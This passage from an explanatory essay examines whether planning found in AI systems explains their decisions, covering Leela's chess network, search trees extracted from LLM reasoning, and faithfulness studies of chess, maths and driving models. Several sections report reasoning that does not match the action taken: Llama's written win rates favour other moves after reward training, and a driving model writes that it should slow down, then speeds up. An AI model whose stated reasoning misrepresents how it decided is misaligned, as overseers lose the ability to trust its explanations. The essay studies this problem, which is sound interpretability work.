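The network plays queen to c8, which leaves Black about five pawns behind. The next three moves on layer 0's list are also queen captures, so the high figure at that layer isn't evidence of look-ahead. The 88.3% at layer 12 is more interesting because that layer contains the attention head that Jenner and colleagues identified. Cutting that head's connection from the third move to the first lowers the final probability of the winning move from 5.8% to 1.0%.

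### Look-ahead that works and loses

Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles, using the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, and compared them with 23,601 that the network solved. They also required the network to find the rest of the winning line once someone had played the first move for it. They then repeated the three tests:

- Patching showed the same pattern as in solved puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects.
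- Cutting the single attention connection lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of forgotten puzzles.
- Probes read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

By a stricter criterion based on patching, Sandmann and colleagues found look-ahead in 85.9% of the forgotten puzzles they could test. Look-ahead may not have produced the solution in all of them, since a preference for captures can also lead to the right move. To check, they took the puzzles where look-ahead was present and the right move still ranked first at the second-to-last layer. Cutting the look-ahead connections in two heads displaced the right move from first place in 44.4% of these puzzles, compared with 7.5% when they cut other strong connections. They treat 44.4% as a lower bound because the information may have other routes. Look-ahead therefore seems to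 have been necessary for the intermediate solution in many forgotten puzzles, but the test doesn't show that it was necessary in most.

The network's value output also favours the right move. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, it gives a higher chance of winning to the position after the right move than to the position after the move the network chose. But this comparison requires someone to play each move and give the network the new position. The average estimated chance of winning is 21.6% in the original position and 75.6% after the right move, so the value output doesn't yet reflect the win when the network has to choose.

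### Finding the rival influence

In 87.3% of forgotten puzzles the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network instead plays a quiet move, one with no capture or check. Sandmann and colleagues therefore suspected that a learned preference for safe play overrides the look-ahead.

They measured it with concepts from the evaluation code of Stockfish 8, such as the safety of a player's king, as McGrath and colleagues had for AlphaZero. For each layer, they calculated how much its favoured moves would change each concept on average:

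$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\left[c(s_m) - c(s)\right]$$

Here $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability that layer $\ell$ gives to move *m*, *c* is the concept's value, *s* is the current position and $s_m$ is the position after the move. Across 10,000 positions from games between chess programs, early and middle layers favoured moves that threaten the opponent. Later layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

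To test whether this shift causes the losses, they calculated the direction in the activations that makes the network give more weight to the opponent's threats, and pushed the activations the opposite way at layer 13. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 ordinary puzzles, its success rate rose from 88.6% to about 92.4%. It newly solved 519 puzzles but failed 129 that it had solved before. Pushing in random directions helped much less.

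This is good evidence that caution matters, but it doesn't show that caution explains each recovered puzzle. With the same push, the network also solved 34.4% of the ordinary puzzles that no layer had solved, where there was no earlier solution to recover. So the push does more than stop the network from overriding a correct move; it makes the network bolder in general, and bold moves are often right in puzzles. The push was also large, about half the typical length of the activations.

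Sandmann and colleagues checked whether their concepts merely stand in for types of move, such as captures and checks. Concepts more closely tied to move types steered somewhat better, but the three concepts about threats and the opponent's king steered better than expected from their ties to move types. The researchers don't claim to know how the network implements its preference for safety.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, come closer to that for a single position in a newer Leela network. They broke the network's computation into features, many of which correspond to ideas such as "the opponent's queen threatens checkmate", and traced which features influenced each candidate move. White could checkmate at once by capturing on h7 with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture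 35.8%. They traced this preference to features that put too much weight on what the pawn on g2 has to defend. This identifies what competed with the checkmate in terms a chess player can check, although they offer it as a possible mechanism.

### Influential but outvoted

Suppose the delivery robot has no sensor, so it gives a 0.2 probability that the bridge is closed and estimates 16 minutes by the bridge and 20 by the road. An engineer has added a caution term of 6 minutes to any route over water. The bridge now scores 22, so the robot takes the road.

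If we inspected only the robot's calculation of travel times, we would find a correct plan that favours the bridge. The calculation would also pass a simple causal test. Lowering the belief to 0.1 reduces the bridge's time to 13 minutes and its score to 19, so the robot would cross. The calculation therefore influences this robot's choice, unlike that of the robot that always took the road after dark, but something else outweighed it.

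Leela's look-ahead has the same limitation as the 16 minutes. It is true and causally relevant that Leela looked ahead, but this doesn't explain why it played queen to c8 rather than capturing on f1, since the look-ahead supported the capture. Finding a planning process inside a network is therefore not enough to explain its choice, even if the process is correct and the network uses it. Researchers could easily miss this if they study only positions where the plan and the move agree, as Jenner and colleagues did.

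An explanation must also identify the rival influence and measure its weight in the same units as the plan's. The f1 puzzle allows a rough comparison. Cutting the look-ahead connection lowers the log odds of the capture by 1.8, while the network's last two layers lower them by 4.8. But 4.8 isn't the weight of caution, because those layers do many other things. To measure caution's weight, researchers would have to remove only the preference for safety in this position and see whether the capture becomes the network's top choice. They would also have to check that the same edit doesn't change the network's choice in positions where caution wasn't the reason for it.

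Sandmann and colleagues conclude that the network probably prefers the wrong move because it learned a habit that is sensible in most games and applied it where it fails. Leela's policy learns to match the share of visits that a search gives to each move. The researchers ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, and on average it gave 93.1% of its visits to the right move, so training on these positions would have favored the solution. The last layer does far more good than harm overall. Without it, the network would get the first move right in only 76.7% of the puzzles that it now solves.

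### Leela with its search switched on

People normally run Leela as an engine that adds a search on top of the network, and the search corrects most of these mistakes. Sandmann and colleagues ran the engine on the 8,648 forgotten puzzles with different limits on the number of positions it could search. They also tried a version that takes its move probabilities from the second-to-last layer. The table shows how often each played the right first move.

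| Positions searched | Normal network | Second-to-last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

The engine scores 0.0% with one position because it plays the network's top-ranked move, and the puzzles were chosen so that this move is wrong. With more positions, the search eventually tries the sacrifice, and the network's value output usually rates the resulting position as winning.

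The finding about the network therefore doesn't carry over directly to the engine. If the engine plays the sacrifice after searching 2,048 positions, it does so because the move has a high average value and most of the visits in the search tree. The network's caution explains only why the engine needed so much search to choose it. With eight positions, the engine still gets 46.3% of these puzzles wrong, probably in part because of the network's caution.

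With the settings used in training, search still missed the solution in 49 of the forgotten puzzles, although Stockfish confirmed that the move wins in all of them. In most of these, the value output rates the position after the winning move as lost, so the search soon stops exploring that move. In those cases, the engine's mistake comes from a wrong evaluation, as KataGo's does with the ring of stones.

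## Language models that write out their search

Researchers needed probes, patching and steering to find out which lines Leela's network had worked out. These methods seem unnecessary for reasoning models, which are language models that write out their working before they answer. In a board game, the working includes candidate moves, the opponent's likely replies and a verdict on each.

Suppose a reasoning model drives the delivery robot. After the sensor reports "closed", the model writes that the bridge has an even chance of being closed, that the bridge would take 25 minutes on average and the road 20, and that it will take the road. This meets the content test because the sentences are about a bridge and travel times. The original robot could show the same figures, but it took them from the calculation that chose the route. The language model's sentences are output, like the route, and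 may not faithfully describe the process that produced the choice.

There is good reason to expect the sentences to affect the model's choice, because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes each token from all the text before it. When the robot's model writes "road", its input includes its own figures of 25 and 20 minutes. But the input also includes the sensor report, and the model could choose the road from that report without using its arithmetic. An engineer can test this by changing the 25 to 15 and letting the model finish the text again.

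### Turning written reasoning into trees

For *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 9,696 reasoning traces from 14 language models playing four-in-a-row. In their version, players take turns marking any empty square on a board of 4 rows and 9 columns, and the first to get four in a line wins.

Another language model, GPT-5, converted each trace into a search tree. To check the conversion, a person also converted 140 of the traces by hand. GPT-5's tree was identical to the person's for 75% of these traces, and typically differed by a single move for the rest. GPT-5 found 97% of the first moves the person marked, and 84% of the moves four steps deep.

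Chen and colleagues then asked how each model gets from its tree to its move. They compared four rules, all of which score a position by features such as how many pieces each side has in a row:

- **No tree.** Score the position after every legal move and ignore the trace.
- **First move only.** Do the same, but only for the moves that the model wrote down as candidates.
- **Full tree.** Score the positions at the ends of the written lines and work backwards, assuming that each side picks its best move.
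- **Discounted tree.** Work backwards in the same way, but give deeper positions less weight, by a factor fitted to each model.

Some invented scores show how the rules can disagree:

| Move | In the written tree? | Score right after the move | Score after the opponent's best written reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 6 | −4 |
| B | yes | 3 | 2 |
| C | no | 7 | not considered |

The best move is C with no tree, A under the first-move rule, and B with the full tree, because the opponent has a strong reply to A. With the discounted tree, it is A or B, depending on how much weight the reply gets.

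Thirteen of the 14 models had enough usable turns to fit the rules, and the first-move rule best predicted the choices of all 13. The discounted rule's fitted weight for deeper positions was near zero, which also suggests that the replies and counter-replies the models wrote out had little effect on their choices.

This result could be an artefact if the scoring features happened to suit shallow search, so the researchers repeated the analysis with generic features that assumed nothing about which patterns matter. The first-move rule still beat the full tree for all 13 models, although three of them now gave deeper positions some weight (0.21, 0.23 and 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1). The researchers also simulated players that followed one rule or the other, and the method identified the right rule in both cases for 12 of the 13 models.

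The score for a position includes the opponent's threats, so a player using the first-move rule can still avoid a move that lets the opponent complete a line next turn. The rule's advantage over the no-tree rule comes partly from how the turns were selected. Chen and colleagues left out turns in which the model played a move that it had not written down as a candidate, and a rule that considers only candidates is bound to do well on the rest. This exclusion doesn't affect the comparison between the first-move rule and the full tree, because both use the same candidates.

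### Deleting parts of the reasoning

A rule can fit a model's choices without describing what caused them, so Chen and colleagues also edited the traces of three models. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled every paragraph by its role and by the candidate move it belonged to. The researchers then deleted selected paragraphs, gave each model its shortened trace as its own reasoning, and had it answer straight away.

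They always deleted the paragraphs that announced the final decision, so that the model couldn't copy it. This deletion alone changed the move in at most 2.1% of turns. They then also deleted everything about the chosen move and restored it in stages. For comparison, they did the same to the longest analysis of a move the model had rejected. The table gives the share of turns in which each of the three models changed its move.

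| Reasoning removed | Chosen move | Rejected move |
|---|---|---|
| All analysis of the move | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| All except its first-step analysis | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
| As above, with deeper analysis restored too | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

The written reasoning only partly passes the causal test. Deleting the analysis of the chosen move often made the models play a different one, and restoring only the paragraphs about the first step nearly undid this. Restoring the analysis of replies as well, which looks most like planning, made almost no further difference. Even without any of this analysis, the models still played the original move in 40% to 68% of turns, presumably because they still had the board and the rest of the text.

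The experiment can't rule out one way that deeper analysis could affect the model's choice. Suppose a model writes one paragraph asking "What about the centre square?", a second working through two replies and counter-replies, and a third concluding "So the centre square is strong." The third paragraph mentions only the first move, so the researchers would probably restore it with the first-step analysis. If the replies had led the model to that verdict, deleting them afterwards would change nothing because the verdict would remain. The fitted rules make this less likely, since choices that depended on such verdicts should follow the full tree. But the full tree used the researchers' scores for the final positions, which the model may have judged differently.

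These models probably choose a square because, of the candidates they considered, the position right after it looked best. A model might instead explain that the opponent would have to block, which would open a second line. That may be in the trace and true of the board, but it probably isn't why the model chose the square. The list of candidates also explains a lot for models that write down only a few, because a square on a short list already has a good chance of being played. Models that considered more candidates also won more games, while search depth was a weaker predictor of winning.

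Chen and colleagues suggest several reasons why the models neglect deep lines. Passing values back up a tree may be hard for a language model when the values are scattered over a long text. Models may also have learned to react to obvious threats. Or they may be right to give their deeper lines less weight, because an imagined board becomes less reliable with each move.

These results come from one small game and cover only models whose full reasoning is available, mostly open models from 2025. The tournament included 13 others, among them GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, that show users only a summary of their reasoning, so nobody outside the companies that make them can extract their search trees.

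### When the written search does the work

Models can also learn to use a written search. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, trained a language model on game data and then on search trees written out as text. The prompt sets how many moves to consider and how far ahead to look. The model then lists the values of the moves, writes out and evaluates the positions they lead to, and gives its choice. The tree had the requested shape in 99.6% of 5,980 positions.

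The model played better chess when the prompt asked for a larger tree. In one example, it first ranked a move to d6 highest, but after looking one step further into its top three moves, it switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move. It very plausibly switched because of what it wrote about the next position, since in each training example the choice followed from the values in the tree. Reasoning models are usually trained with rewards only for the final answer.

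A bigger tree is also a longer text, though, and extra text could help a model for reasons unrelated to its meaning. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested this with small models trained from scratch to find paths through mazes of 30 by 30 squares. The training text for each maze contained the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm that always extends the path with the lowest sum of distance covered and estimated distance left. They trained other models on text with the search steps swapped between mazes, so that the steps were unrelated to the maze they accompanied.

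The models trained on swapped steps solved about as many mazes as those trained on correct steps, and did better on unfamiliar types of maze. Relying on irrelevant steps wouldn't have helped a model in training, so this result alone doesn't show that the models trained on correct steps didn't use theirs. But those models also often wrote an invalid search and then gave a correct path. In these cases, the written search can't be how the model derived the path, even though it looks like it.

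The evidence for search is also weak in tic-tac-toe, a game small enough to check in full. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, trained small language models to write reasoning and then a move. A player that works out the replies should pick the corresponding move when the board is rotated or mirrored. Their best model did so only about 57% of the time, though some of the mismatches could be equally good moves, since many positions have several. Training had mainly strengthened the network's representations of information already in the prompt, such as whose turn it was. Its representations of tactical ideas, such as having to block, remained weak.

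### Comparisons that favour a different move

The delivery robot's explanation compared 25 minutes with 20. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two language models to explain chess moves in a similar way. Each model lists a few candidate moves, with an expected continuation and a win rate for each, and then names the best. A program can check whether the chosen move has the highest stated win rate.

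| Training | Correct move | Named move has the highest written win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of the format only | 21.2%, 21.5% | 96.1%, 97.8% |
| Then rewards for the move | 53.4%, 54.1% | 72.1%, 31.2% |
| Then rewards for the move and the written steps | 53.6%, 54.5% | 97.8%, 98.5% |

The two figures in each cell are for Qwen3-8B and a version of Llama. Training with rewards for good moves made both models much stronger, but their choices no longer reliably followed their comparisons. In 69% of positions, the Llama model's figures favoured a different move from the one it played, so the written comparison can't explain why it chose that move over the other. Leela's network also overrides its own solutions, but researchers had to read its intermediate layers to discover that, whereas here readers can see it in the written figures.

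Rewarding the written steps as well restored the link between the written comparison of win rates and the move, without reducing playing strength. The comparison could therefore explain the move, but a model could also choose a move first and then write win rates to suit it. Changing one of the written win rates and checking whether the move changes accordingly would distinguish the two.

### Can a reader tell which steps mattered?

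A reasoning trace may run to hundreds of steps, so anyone using it as an explanation has to pick out the important ones. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how well the text allows this. They define the importance of a step as the change it makes to the chance that the model reaches the answer it finally gave:

$$A_t = P(\text{same answer} \mid \text{text including step } t) - P(\text{same answer} \mid \text{text before step } t)$$

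They estimated each probability by cutting the trace at that point, letting the model continue it 50 times, and counting how often it reached the same answer. They called a step consequential if they were 95% sure it had shifted the probability by more than 0.1.

One trace, on a geometry problem, contains two steps that raise the possibility of a mistake, and their wording doesn't show which one mattered. The first, about the problem setup, had no effect. The second, about the coordinates of one point, uncovered a wrong sign and raised the probability from about 52% to 94%.

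Du and colleagues studied small models in the Qwen3 family as they solved mathematics problems from six standard collections. For the smallest model, only 1.8% of steps were consequential. When other language models tried to find these steps by reading the solutions, the best one scored about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Readers trained for the task did better, but mostly on solutions that ended in a wrong answer. In those solutions, 55–60% of the steps they ranked in the top 0.5% by importance were consequential, close to the achievable maximum of about 61%. When the final answer was right, only 8–16% were, although the achievable maximum was 72%.

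This difference probably arises because wrong answers often come from the model suddenly announcing an answer at the end, which is easy to spot, while the turning point in a correct answer can look like any other line of algebra.

Many problems had no turning point. When the smallest model ran in its "thinking" mode, which produces long reasoning, 61% of its responses were already more likely than not to end correctly before the first step. The researchers also asked this model for verdicts on 100 stories about everyday moral conflicts. Without a hint, 58% of its responses contained at least one consequential step. When the prompt suggested a verdict, the model agreed 95% of the time, and only 15% of its responses contained such a step. The hint had mostly settled the answer before the model began reasoning.

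A step that scores zero may still have mattered, though. Du and colleagues describe a model that evaluates a logical expression and would get it right from any starting point. Writing down an intermediate result doesn't raise the model's chance of success, so the step scores zero, yet a wrong intermediate result might have led to a wrong answer. Their measure finds steps that changed the chance of success, while Woodward's test would also count a step if altering it would have changed the answer. The readers in this study were language models, and a good mathematician might find more of the pivotal steps.

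In chess, the understanding test can be more direct and check whether an explanation helps a reader work out the move. Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, had GPT-4.1-mini explain its moves in endgame puzzles, removed every mention of the move from each explanation, and asked two other language models to guess the move.

| What the reader saw | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-32B |
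|---|---|---|
| Position only | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Position and explanation, move removed | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| Position and full explanation | 68.0% | 73.7% |

Almost all the help came from the name of the move. Comments about active kings and passed pawns added almost nothing, though both readers were poor at chess and often failed to name any move, so a strong player might have learned more. Parfenova also found that an explanation can influence a choice even when it is irrelevant. A third model was less likely to rank the correct move among its top three when the prompt included an explanation from a different puzzle. With short explanations, the rate fell from 42% to 26%.

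The reasoning of better models may not be easier to follow. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave weaker language models unfinished traces from 12 reasoning models and measured how well the weaker models could complete the tasks. Across 84,000 traces, those from the best-performing models were among the least useful to the weaker models.

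### Robots that state their reasons

A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and instructions and outputs movements. Some of these models first write out their reasoning, for example that a tree blocks the lane, the next lane is clear, and the car should therefore change lanes. If this reasoning produces the movement, the car should no longer change lanes when the tree is removed.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, first compared two versions of Alpamayo, a driving model, on 200 scenes. One had learned from annotated examples, and the other was trained further with rewards. A person judged whether the written reasoning had changed and whether it fitted the scene. The further training often brought the planned path closer to a human driver's even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse, so the driving could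 improve without better reasoning.

They then split their own driving model's reasoning into a scene description, a justification and a decision, and used Gemini 3.1 Pro to check whether each part was consistent with the next. Gemini had already agreed with the majority of four human judges on 87–95% of test cases. The table gives the share of consistent cases on about 20,000 scenes from Germany, which was not in the training data.

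| Check | Examples only | Rewards for the path | Rewards for path and consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description fits the camera image | 48.0% | 51.7% | 69.2% |
| Justification fits the description | 68.5% | 72.7% | 86.4% |
| Decision fits the justification | 95.1% | 95.5% | 97.3% |
| Path fits the decision | 60.1% | 73.6% | 82.5% |
| Path fits the justification | 43.2% | 59.1% | 71.1% |
| Overall | 27.7% | 43.4% | 61.4% |

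The written decision nearly always follows from the written justification, so someone who reads only the text would find little wrong with it. But before the reward training, the description matched the camera image less than half the time, and the path also matched the justification less than half the time. Rewarding consistency helped a lot and increased the path error by only about 4%.

For a harder test, the researchers used an image generator to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. They counted how often a model recognised the hazard in its reasoning and responded to it for that reason. Their model did this in 7.6% of scenes (about five) and the newer Alpamayo-1.5 in 4.6% (about three), which they report as a 1.6-fold improvement. With a cyclist in the road, the version trained only on path accuracy wrote that it should slow down, but then sped up.

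Foutter and colleagues point out that consistency is necessary for faithful reasoning but not sufficient. A model could write a perfectly consistent account and still compute its path in some other way, as the robot with the rule for driving after dark did. To rule this out, researchers have to change the text and see whether the movement changes.

In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) altered the written reasoning of driving models from the carmaker Li Auto and found that this strongly affected performance. Their model writes its reasoning and then chooses a direction. It scored 72.1 out of 100 with its own reasoning. The score fell to 11.8 when the researchers replaced the reasoning with a fixed text that didn't fit the scene, and to 16.8 when they kept the model's own description of the scene and only flipped the direction words at random.

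This is the strongest evidence here that written reasoning can control an action, but it leaves open which part of the reasoning does so. Flipping "left" to "right" changes the conclusion but not the reasons. The model may have settled on "left" from the camera image, written some reasons and the word "left", and then copied that word into its answer. In that case, the text would pass on the decision, but the stated reasons would not have produced it. In a second task, where the model plots an exact path to a target, the output depended much less on the text. The wrong reasoning increased the average error only from 1.83 to 2.00 metres.

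The researchers then trained the model to choose first and explain afterwards instead. Its score rose to 74.5%, compared with 73.5% for a version that wrote no reasoning. In a set of robot-arm tasks, the success rate was 62.0% without reasoning, 67.1% with reasoning before the action and 69.2% with reasoning after it. Learning to write explanations seems to improve these models even when the explanation comes too late to influence the action. Weaker driving models did benefit from reasoning first, and so did the strong one when the researchers improved its training explanations.

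Engineers who want the best performance may therefore prefer that the model give its choice before its explanation, even though the explanation then can't affect the choice. Such an explanation is like the expected times the delivery robot displays on a screen, which may be correct but don't affect its route.
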